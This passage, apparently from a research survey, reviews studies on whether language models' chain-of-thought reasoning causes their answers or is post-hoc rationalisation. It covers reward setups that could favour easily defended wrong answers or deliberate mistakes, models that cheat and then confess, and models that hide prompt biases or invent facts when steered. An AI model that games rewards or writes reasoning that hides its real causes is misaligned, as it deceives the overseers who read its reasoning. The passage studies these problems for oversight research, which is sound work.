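| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 2B | 27.72 | 26.94 | 29.17 |
| | 7B | 24.78 | 28.11 | 29.39 |
| MathVista | 2B | 44.90 | 48.50 | 48.80 |
| | 7B | 64.60 | 62.00 | 59.10 |
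| MathVision | 2B | 16.45 | 14.80 | 13.49 |
| | 7B | 21.71 | 21.71 | 18.09 |

Li and colleagues tested whether reasoning before the answer slows down learning, and their results partly support that idea. Moving the reasoning from before the answer to after it helped most on PuzzleVQA, but it didn't help the larger model on mathematics. Reasoning after the answer did worse than no reasoning in six of the ten rows, though it did better than no reasoning for the larger model on both mathematics benchmarks.

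Unlike in the distillation experiments, no teacher wrote these explanations, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format complete. The training method, GRPO, generates several outputs for each question and makes a whole output more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. It therefore reinforces poor explanations that follow correct answers and discourages sensible ones that follow wrong answers. This probably adds noise to the training without teaching the model anything about the questions.

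The gains in mathematics are harder to explain this way. The version that explained afterwards was prompted to give reasons, while the version without reasoning was prompted to answer directly, so some of the difference may come from the prompts rather than the training.

### One reward for the answer and its explanation

If the reward does depend on the quality of the explanation, reinforcement learning can change which answers a model prefers. Let R(y, c) be the reward for an output with answer y and rationale c. The average reward that the model can expect after choosing y is:

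V(y) = Σ p(c | x, y) × R(y, c), summed over all rationales c

The average reward over all outputs is then J = Σ p(y | x) × V(y). Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and the model chooses A with probability p. As in a real model, p depends on an internal score θ, through p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). If V stays fixed, the effect of raising θ is:

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) × [V(A) − V(B)]

When a model can answer A or B, training makes A more likely only if A earns more reward on average than B. This includes the reward for the rationale written after the answer, so an answer can become more likely because it is easy to justify, even if it is wrong.

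Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and up to 2 points for a convincing rationale. Answer A is correct but hard to justify, and answer B is a common misconception that is easy to defend.

| Answer | Points for the answer | Average points for the rationale | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Suppose the model initially chooses A, the correct answer, 60% of the time. Then p(1 − p) is 0.24, and the gradient is 0.24 × (1.4 − 1.6) = −0.048. One training step of size 1 lowers the probability of A from 60% to 58.8%. If only the points for the answer counted towards the choice of answer, the gradient would be 0.24 × (1 − 0) = 0.24, and the same size of step would raise the probability to 65.6%. Repeating the first kind of step would eventually make the model choose B almost every time.

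This view is compatible with the causal mask because the effect builds up over many runs, as training makes the model more likely to give answers that have tended to come before highly rated explanations.

A combined reward can also help training favor the correct answer. If the two rationale scores in the table were swapped, making the correct answer easier to defend, the gradient would be 0.24 × (2.6 − 0.4) = 0.528, more than twice what the answer's points alone would give. Rewarding explanations may therefore be useful when a grader can check an argument more reliably than a bare answer, but it is risky when the grader mostly rewards what sounds convincing.

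Fei and colleagues used a combined reward of this kind, adding the rewards for correctness, format and consistency and applying the total to the whole output. In principle, this could favour deliberate mistakes. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 30% of the time and judges its solution correctly 60% of the time, with each judgement scored as either right or wrong. Leaving aside the format reward, an honest attempt earns 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 points on average. An obviously wrong answer that the model correctly labels as wrong earns 0 + 1 = 1. The researchers report no such behaviour, and accuracy generally rose. Their training also included correct solutions as examples, which would have discouraged deliberate mistakes.

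### Separate rewards and confessions

A developer can avoid this problem by giving the answer and the rationale separate rewards. Let r(y) be the reward for the answer and r(c) the reward for the rationale. Each training step then follows:

[r(y) − average r(y)] × ∇ log p(y | x) + [r(c) − average r(c) for the same y] × ∇ log p(c | x, y)

The first term changes how likely the answer is, and it does not include the rationale's reward. The second term compares each rationale only with other rationales for the same answer, so an answer does not become more likely because it is easy to defend.

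Tan and colleagues did this in the last stage of their mathematics training. The model wrote four post-thoughts about a single solution. A post-thought earned 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −0.1 for none. The researchers compared each post-thought's score with the average of the four. A separate check of the final answer determined the reward for the solution.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies the same principle in an early proof of concept that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. The model writes this confession as a second output, which is rewarded only for honesty. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in. A model that misbehaved can collect the reward for confessing and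 keep any reward it earned by misbehaving.

Suppose a model earns 1 point by cheating on a test and can earn another by confessing honestly. If it lost the first point by confessing, it would end up with 1 point whether it confessed or lied, so training would give it no incentive to confess. If it keeps the first point, it gets 2 points for confessing and 1 for lying. The researchers expect that letting the model keep the first point will make confessions as honest as possible.

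The reward for the confession must also stay out of the reward for the main output. Otherwise, as in the example with A and B, training could favour behaviour that is easy to report accurately over good behaviour. Even with separate rewards, the same weights produce both outputs, so learning to confess could still change how a model behaves in its main task, and the rewards alone don't determine whether that change would be an improvement.

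### Explanations written from the answer and placed before it

A developer can also have a model write reasons for a known answer and then put those reasons before the answer in the training data. The reasons are post-hoc when first written, but a model trained on them learns to write reasons before it answers, so they can affect its answer.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this to help GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, learn from problems it could not solve. Their method repeats the following steps:

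1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training problem, and the researchers keep the outputs with correct answers.
2. For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The researchers call this rationalization.
3. They remove the hints, so that the model appears to have found the reasoning without help.
4. They train the original model on both sets of reasoning and start again with the result.

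On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 60.0% accuracy when trained only on answers, 68.8% with the method but without rationalization, and 72.5% with both. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. Rationalization had little chance to help on GSM8K because it supplied the reasoning for only 0.5% of the training problems. Rationalization also sped up learning considerably. With it, accuracy on adding two-digit numbers rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round of training.

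Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this to work. If r is the reasoning, then:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

Ideally, reasoning sampled with the answer given would be reasoning the model could have produced without it, weighted toward reasoning that leads to the correct answer. Putting the answer in the prompt as a hint only approximates this. With the answer in the prompt, the model may write steps it would never have produced otherwise, or steps that don't support the answer at all. Checking that the output ends in the correct answer can't detect this, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

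Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied this mismatch in newer models. One of their measures is how much easier each word of the reasoning is to predict when the model can see the answer:

trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

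H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. High trajectory anchoring means that the answer guided the reasoning at each step. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the reasoning shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but trajectory anchoring rose by about 11%. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear. Trajectory anchoring fell by about 30% when they instead had the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation, without specific results.

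Peng and colleagues then trained models on reasoning written with the answer in view, using 100,000 general user requests. Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, and from 58.1% to 49.5% on science questions. When the reasoning came from a teacher model they had trained to write outlines first, it scored 44.2% and 56.6%. They argue that reasoning written with the answer in view teaches a model to move confidently and directly toward an answer, which fails when it doesn't already have one.

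Their data support a weaker version of this claim. The training requests contained little difficult mathematics, so part of the drop on AIME may come from training on other kinds of text. In a smaller but fairer comparison, models were trained on 16,000 examples and tested on open-ended requests. They scored 45.2 when the teacher had reasoned in the ordinary way and 44.0 when it had written its reasoning from a known answer. That difference is small, and the version with outlines from the trained teacher scored 55.1.

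The models' starting abilities may explain why this kind of training helped GPT-J and hurt Qwen3-8B. GPT-J could barely reason before training, so even flawed examples could teach it something, and it saw hints only for problems it had failed. Qwen3-8B already reasoned well, and all of its new examples came from a model that could see the answer.

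## The view that reasoning written before an answer may not cause it either

Qwen3-8B trained on reasoning that came before the answers, but the model that wrote the reasoning had already been given them. A model that isn't given the answer might do something similar. It could arrive at an answer while processing the question, then write reasoning that leads to it. Someone reading the output could not tell this apart from reasoning that determined the answer.

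Reasoning written before an answer could have influenced it, but its position doesn't show whether the effect was large, small or absent. Few researchers would deny that some such reasoning is post-hoc. Researchers disagree about how much of it is and whether the available tests can measure this.

### Truncating, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Much of the later research builds on four tests that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023 on an assistant model with 175 billion weights. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. One test cut the reasoning short and another added a mistake, as already mentioned. The researchers made the cut before the first sentence and after each sentence in turn. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three had probably not affected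 it.

The researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original reasoning they kept, then measured the area above the curve. An area of zero would mean that the answer never changed, and a larger area means that it depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
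|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
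| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but less than 10% on each of the three science sets. How much the answers depended on the reasoning was barely related to how much the reasoning raised accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than on any task except AQuA. Reasoning can change many answers and leave accuracy about the same if it makes as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

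The other two tests checked whether a chain of thought might help for some reason other than what it says. Replacing the chain with a row of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question, did not raise accuracy. The extra computation from a longer text was therefore not enough to help. Accuracy stayed about the same when a model reworded the chain, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact phrasing. Where reasoning did help, its visible content was the most likely cause.

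On most tasks, the answers of larger models depended less on their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model can more often answer without any reasoning. Their results are consistent with this, since the answers depended least on the reasoning in the three tasks where the model scored above 80% without it.

### Removing the reasoning and reversing it

Deleting a chain of thought can change far fewer answers than replacing it with a misleading one. In the anachronism task that Cox and colleagues used, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed 2% of Gemma 2 9B's answers, while replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 70%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 6% and 78%.

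A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose the model's answer depends on a score, to which the question contributes a and the reasoning contributes b:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b))

Suppose the question adds 1 to the score for yes and the model's own reasoning adds 3, which makes the probability of yes 98%. Without the reasoning, the probability is 73%. With reasoning that argues equally strongly for no, the score is 1 − 3 = −2 and the probability falls to 12%. Removing the reasoning would usually leave the answer unchanged and reversing it would usually flip the answer, although the original reasoning added the same 3 to the score in both cases.

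Cox and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the answer forms before the reasoning, but later text can override it. In the simple model, however, the original reasoning also made the early answer considerably more certain. An experiment that only counts how many answers change when the reasoning is removed would miss this effect, so a low count is weaker evidence of post-hoc reasoning than it appears. Measuring the answer's probability would be more sensitive.

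### When a test measures copying

Many chains of thought state the answer in their last line, and the model can then copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed that this can badly distort a test that corrupts the reasoning. Garcia gave GSM8K problems to Qwen 2.5 3B along with the benchmark's worked solutions, which end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". The model answered 97% of the problems correctly. Corrupting the first or middle third of each solution did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it to 21%.

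Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the sentence that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Most of the original effect therefore came from that sentence rather than from calculations in the last third.

In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the last line independently. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

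| Reasoning | Last line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Wrong reasoning had almost no effect when its last line was correct, and a wrong last line usually overrode correct reasoning. Some larger models were much harder to mislead. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion weights) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B only 1% of the time, though the 7B test used a more forceful ending. The 32B model still got 94% of the problems right, compared with 30% when it saw only the question, so it was evidently using the intermediate steps.

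The same problem may affect the truncation test by Lanham and colleagues. In their percentage problem, the chain of thought ended by naming option D as correct, before the researchers asked for the answer. Cutting the last sentence removed the stated answer along with any reasoning in that sentence, so the test may overstate how much the answers depended on the reasoning. The test that added mistakes to the chain is less vulnerable, because the model wrote the rest of the chain itself, including any statement of the answer.

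When Garcia examined models during generation, they had settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases, so the results also don't show that models ignore their reasoning as they write it. A model may work out an answer step by step and still copy the last line of a finished solution it is given.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues left the reasoning alone and put a bias into the prompt, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). These biases changed the models' answers, and the models wrote plausible reasoning for the new answers without mentioning the bias. According to Cox and colleagues, a 2025 study that added hints to the questions found that models disclosed using a hint in less than 20% of samples.

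These experiments show that reasoning can omit an important cause of the answer. They don't show that the reasoning had no effect, because the bias might have acted in either of two ways:

bias → reasoning → answer

bias → answer, with reasoning written to match

In the first case, the bias skews the reasoning, which then determines the answer. The reasoning is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the bias, but it is not post-hoc.

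Biased prompts are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. The researchers asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the order reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered correctly that the Ajay River, in India, is not south of Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina. Its stated reason was that the river is in the northern hemisphere and Salar de Arizaro is in the southern. Asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it incorrectly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, its stated reason was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

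The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as rationalisation if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No on that group of questions, and its errors leaned the same way. The table shows the rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Pairs counted as rationalisation (%) |
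|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04 |

Models that reason at length before replying had the lowest rates, but more reasoning did not always lower the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate with a limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens than with 1,024. It had declined to answer some questions for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it kept reasoning and invented reasons to answer Yes or No.

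These rates do not measure how often reasoning is post-hoc, because they leave out cases where a model settles on a correct answer early and then writes a sound argument for it. The rates could also be too high, because rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled the direction of causation, but they favour rationalisation, partly because the models' facts changed systematically and partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about newer ones.

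Whether the answer depends on the reasoning is also a poor guide to whether the reasoning is faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared models' answers with and without a chain of thought. The answers mostly stayed the same when a model started with a strong belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when its belief was weak. A strong initial belief may be correct, and reasoning that accurately explains the grounds for it need not change the answer.

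### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Researchers can use probes to look for an early answer without changing the text. Cox and colleagues tested probes on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion weights. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer with yes than to a random question it will answer with no. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

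The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from their results.

| Task | Probe AUC | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Whether an action is socially acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The probes were nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped, and worst on logical deduction, where reasoning first raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that the models often worked out their answers to the logic questions in the written reasoning. But the probes could usually predict the answers to the sports questions, even though reasoning helped there almost as much on average. Perhaps the models started with a fairly reliable answer, which the reasoning sometimes corrected.

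*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a 2026 study of three model families, located such early judgments more precisely. As a model reads the options, its activations at the last few tokens of each option, and at the separator after it, represent whether that option seems correct. Steering the activations along the direction that represents this judgment made the models invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers had chosen. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that require step-by-step mathematics.

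Models trained to reason at length can also lean toward a decision before they start reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call an external tool, such as a weather service. They used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth.

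A successful probe doesn't necessarily detect a decision. Some requests in When2Call come with no tools, so a probe could predict that the model won't call a tool just by detecting that the tool list is empty. Cox and colleagues also think their probes detect general concepts, such as "impossible" in the case of anachronisms, rather than a record of the chosen answer.

An early leaning can also change. In the tool-call experiment, the probes became much less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered later. The decision they predicted at the start matched the one they predicted at the end more than 80% of the time. The early leaning was strong, but reasoning could still have changed the outcome in a substantial minority of cases. Even when the two predictions matched, that doesn't prove the reasoning had no effect, because a model might consider both options and return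 to the first.

### Steering towards another answer

Cox and colleagues used the signal their probes had found to steer the models towards the wrong answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in random directions, for every model and task. The random changes also flipped many answers. When they were strong, the flip rate approached 50%, as expected if they reduced the model to guessing between two options.

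Some of the steered models invented facts. One had answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly, but when the researchers steered it towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed. Others stated the facts correctly and then contradicted them. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

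The contradictions are better evidence than the invented facts that the signal can bypass the reasoning, because nothing in the text supports the new answer. An invented fact may itself have led to the false conclusion. The researchers used a model to classify the outputs and checked its consistency by having it classify a random sample of 200 flipped answers again. In the first round, it had attributed 47 of these to invented premises, 40 to conclusions that didn't follow from true premises, and 108 to reasoning with both faults. Damage to the models' general ability to reason probably explains some of the last group.

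The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards certain answer tokens, without changing any earlier decision. A better test would steer only while the model reads the question, then let it write new reasoning in one condition and force it to reuse its original reasoning in another. If the answer flipped only with new reasoning, that would show that the early leaning affects the answer through the text. If it flipped in both conditions, the leaning could affect the answer without changing the text.

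Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool-call decisions in a similar way, with 100 requests for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the greatest steering strength. GLM-Z1-9B had no setting without reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Suppressing a call, with reasoning | Suppressing a call, without | Inducing a call, with reasoning | Inducing a call, without |
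|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | – | 21 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | – | 79 | – |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool calls. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

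Two other language models then classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original. On When2Call, they agreed about 58 of the 62 calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in the other five it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. Where steering had suppressed a call, the two classifiers agreed about 27 cases. In 18 of these, the reasoning was mainly longer and more hesitant, and none of the 27 relied on invented support.

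Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the invented reasons as rationalisation of a decision already made. Their table suggests that the reasoning also influenced the decisions, because Qwen3-4B's decisions flipped more often with reasoning than without it in all four comparisons. If the decision had already been fixed, turning the reasoning off should have made little difference. But the steering continued throughout the reasoning, so a longer output gave it more chances to act.

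### A reasoning model that steering did not move

The results for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, suggest the opposite. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on it, probes predicted its answers much less well than they had predicted the other models' answers, except on anachronisms. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random changes. Even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9, steering the model along the probe's direction did not change its answers.

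Their explanation is that reinforcement learning made this model rely more on its reasoning. This training rewards correct final answers, so it should encourage a model to write reasoning that helps it reach them. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the steering method failed. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

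Probes trained on it did predict its tool calls well before the reasoning began. So the same model's early leaning can be clear on whether to use a tool and much weaker on a logic question. The task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of model.

### Arithmetic worked out in the text

The clearest evidence that reasoning can determine an answer comes from problems that a model cannot easily solve in its head. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used short chains of equations, such as:

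A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The models followed worked examples in the prompt, writing first that B = 5, then that A = 1 + 5, and finally that A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. In nine models with 3 billion to 34 billion weights, the best probe at any position before the reasoning identified the final answer in only 18–26% of problems. During the reasoning, the figure rose to 93–100%.

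The intermediate value B was easier to decode early, with probe accuracies of 29% to 67% before the reasoning. Some models had apparently begun the calculation while reading the question. To test whether they used this early work, Kudo and colleagues replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's activations with those from a problem with different numbers. Replacing activations in the reasoning could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but replacing those in the question had little effect. The value of B in the reasoning also barely depended on the part of the question where the probes had found early traces of it.

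Each step depended mainly on the equation just before it or on the last place where a needed value appeared. For example, when the model wrote the 5 in A = 1 + 5, it drew on the earlier line B = 5. We would expect this pattern if the model were using its written steps to calculate the answer.

The setting favours that result, however. Kudo and colleagues chose problems that need several steps, prescribed the format of the reasoning, and kept the written text fixed while they replaced the activations. They caution that their results may not carry over to questions that don't need reasoning. They see no real conflict with Cox and colleagues, whose probes did well on common-knowledge questions and poorly on logical deduction. On both accounts, reasoning before an answer matters most when the model cannot reach the answer in a single pass.

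### The case that unfaithfulness is overstated

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argued that many people had drawn too strong a conclusion from the early tests. Those tests ask whether the answer depends on the text of the reasoning alone:

question → reasoning → answer

A model can fail this test and still describe its reasons accurately. If a question is easy, the model may work out the answer and the reasons for it in a single pass, then report both. A model can also pass the test with misleading reasoning, if its answer depends on a message hidden in the text rather than on the visible argument.

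Nostalgebraist compares tests that corrupt a model's reasoning to a strange psychology experiment. Someone asks you which language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control in time to finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you say "French", the experimenter marks you as unfaithful, because your answer doesn't follow from what you said. By this standard, a model would count as faithful only if it repeated an error it could recognise.

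The essay also argues that chains of thought are worth reading because a model has to write down intermediate results and read them again to do a calculation too long for a single pass. Much of the work must therefore go through text that people can inspect. Nostalgebraist still expects misleading reasoning where training discourages a model from revealing its real reasons.

The Paris objection is strong against experiments that edit the reasoning on easy questions, but weaker against Arcuschin and colleagues, who edited nothing and still found that models produced arguments for contradictory answers. The argument about long calculations is strong for problems like those of Kudo and colleagues, but it will cover fewer problems as models become able to solve harder ones in a single pass. A chain of thought is therefore a better guide to how a model solved a problem at the edge of its ability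 than to why it gave an answer it could have given without one.

### Tests that change what they measure

In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found experimental support for the worry about edited reasoning. They had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in steps, a task it might or might not be able to do without writing anything down. To add 111 and 435, it would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed one digit in a step, such as 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, and checked whether the next result changed to match.

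Across all the steps they tested, it did so 39.3% of the time. When the model only had to copy a final sum that the researchers had altered, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues conclude that when it gave the original, the model had determined the answer independently of its reasoning. But the earlier steps were still in the text, so it could also have recovered the right sum from those.

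The researchers then let the model continue freely after an error and read 60 of the results. In 73.3% of them, the model openly corrected the mistake, for example by writing "Wait" and redoing the addition. In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 13.3%, it gave the correct sum even though its written steps led to a different answer, and in 10% it added an unnecessary step that turned the error into part of a correct calculation. Someone who checked only the final answers would count all but the 3.3% as evidence that the reasoning didn't matter, even though a model that finds and corrects a mistake appears to be using its reasoning.

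In one experiment, the researchers recorded how the model distributed its attention on unaltered problems, then forced it to use the same pattern on problems with an altered second step. The next result matched the altered numbers 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the model could adjust its attention freely. The rate was only 14.7% when the model was forced to use attention patterns from other altered problems, so fixing the pattern alone does not explain the increase. The model apparently relies on the second step in ordinary runs, but shifts its attention elsewhere when the numbers look wrong.

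So 21.1% is a poor estimate of how much the step normally matters. The 73.3% is probably closer, but it also comes from an artificial situation, in which the model processes a false sum with attention suited to a true one. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern less clearly in a few other steps, and most of their evidence comes from one model doing simple addition. If other models compensate in the same way, experiments that edit the text will tend to make reasoning look more post-hoc than it is. Experiments could also make reasoning look less post-hoc than it is, since steering and misleading text may create influences that are absent from ordinary runs.

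## Revision, selection, later steps and diffusion models

When GPT-OSS 20B wrote "Wait" and redid an addition, the wrong sum stayed in the text and a second sum followed it. The masking argument applies to the first sum, which no later text could alter. But people usually take a model's last result as its answer, and the model can use its first result, and anything it wrote about that result, when it produces the last one.

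Suppose a model answers y₁, writes a rationale c and then gives a final answer y₂. It draws the final answer from

p(y₂ | x, y₁, c)

The words in c are a rationale written after the answer y₁ and reasoning written before the answer y₂. They can change the final answer, and researchers have measured how often they do.

### Changing a first answer

In mathematics, models rarely change the first answer they write down. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of problems. A separate language model marked every line containing a candidate final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of its marks in a sample of 100 outputs. The researchers then compared each candidate with the one before it.

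In more than 90% of the stretches between candidate answers, a correct answer stayed correct or the model repeated the same wrong one. Stretches that replaced a wrong answer with a correct one mostly made up less than 2%. An output can contain several such stretches, so the effect on final accuracy was a little larger. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

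A check that finds no mistake may still be a real check. Testing this would require planting a wrong first answer. The addition experiments on GPT-OSS 20B came close to that, and the model openly corrected most of the planted errors that the researchers followed up. The low rate of change may therefore partly reflect how often the first answer was already right, or wrong in a way the model could not detect.

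The same study found that text after a first answer matters more in training. Kang, Deng and colleagues made six versions of a set of correct outputs, cutting them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one cut after the sixth answer covered only about half as many questions as the one cut after the first. Training on it still led to final accuracy 4.05 points higher, with 3.75 points from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. This fits the idea that explanations change answers through training, but the trained models also wrote longer outputs and may have reasoned more before answering.

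### Answers the model never wrote down

Other studies of "overthinking" report that further reasoning changes answers far more often. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off a model's reasoning at every line break and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3 gave the correct answer at some cut but a wrong answer at the end in 22.1% of its outputs on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and in 33.3% on the 2025 AIME.

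These rates are compatible with the low ones, because most of those early answers were guesses that the researchers made the model give while it was still working. GPQA questions have four options and Qwen3's reasoning averaged about 125 lines, so a model that wavered would probably guess the right option at least once by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, the rate was higher for open questions (24%) than for multiple-choice ones (11%), though lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions. Luck also matters little on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, but a year's contest has only 30 problems.

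In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers at each point where they cut off the reasoning, to reduce the role of chance. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but final accuracy was 9.03 points below the peak. The gap was 17 points on GPQA and under 2 on a standard mathematics set.

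Some of that 9-point drop is an artifact of the measurement. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at every cut, 16 samples would typically give an estimate off by 12.5 points. An average output had about 32 cuts, and the highest of 32 such estimates would be around 75%, so the method would show a 25-point decline even though accuracy had not changed. This error disappears when the model is always right or always wrong, which may partly explain why the easier mathematics set shows so little decline.

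There is firmer evidence that much reasoning comes after the model has reached its final answer and does not change it. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens across five models came after the model's trial answer first matched its final one.

Reinforcement learning may encourage this. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* that when Qwen3-4B-Base attempted the same problem several times, its successful outputs repeated their answer more often than its unsuccessful ones. The reward covers the whole output, so training also reinforces the repetition. Words such as "verify" and "check" became more common after the correct answer appeared.

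Prompting a model to think again can still help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), running the model a second time with a cue to reconsider raised accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, but on crosswords by less than half a percentage point. The paper found that unprompted changes of approach were rare and did not reliably help, even when the model was uncertain.

### When whole outputs compete

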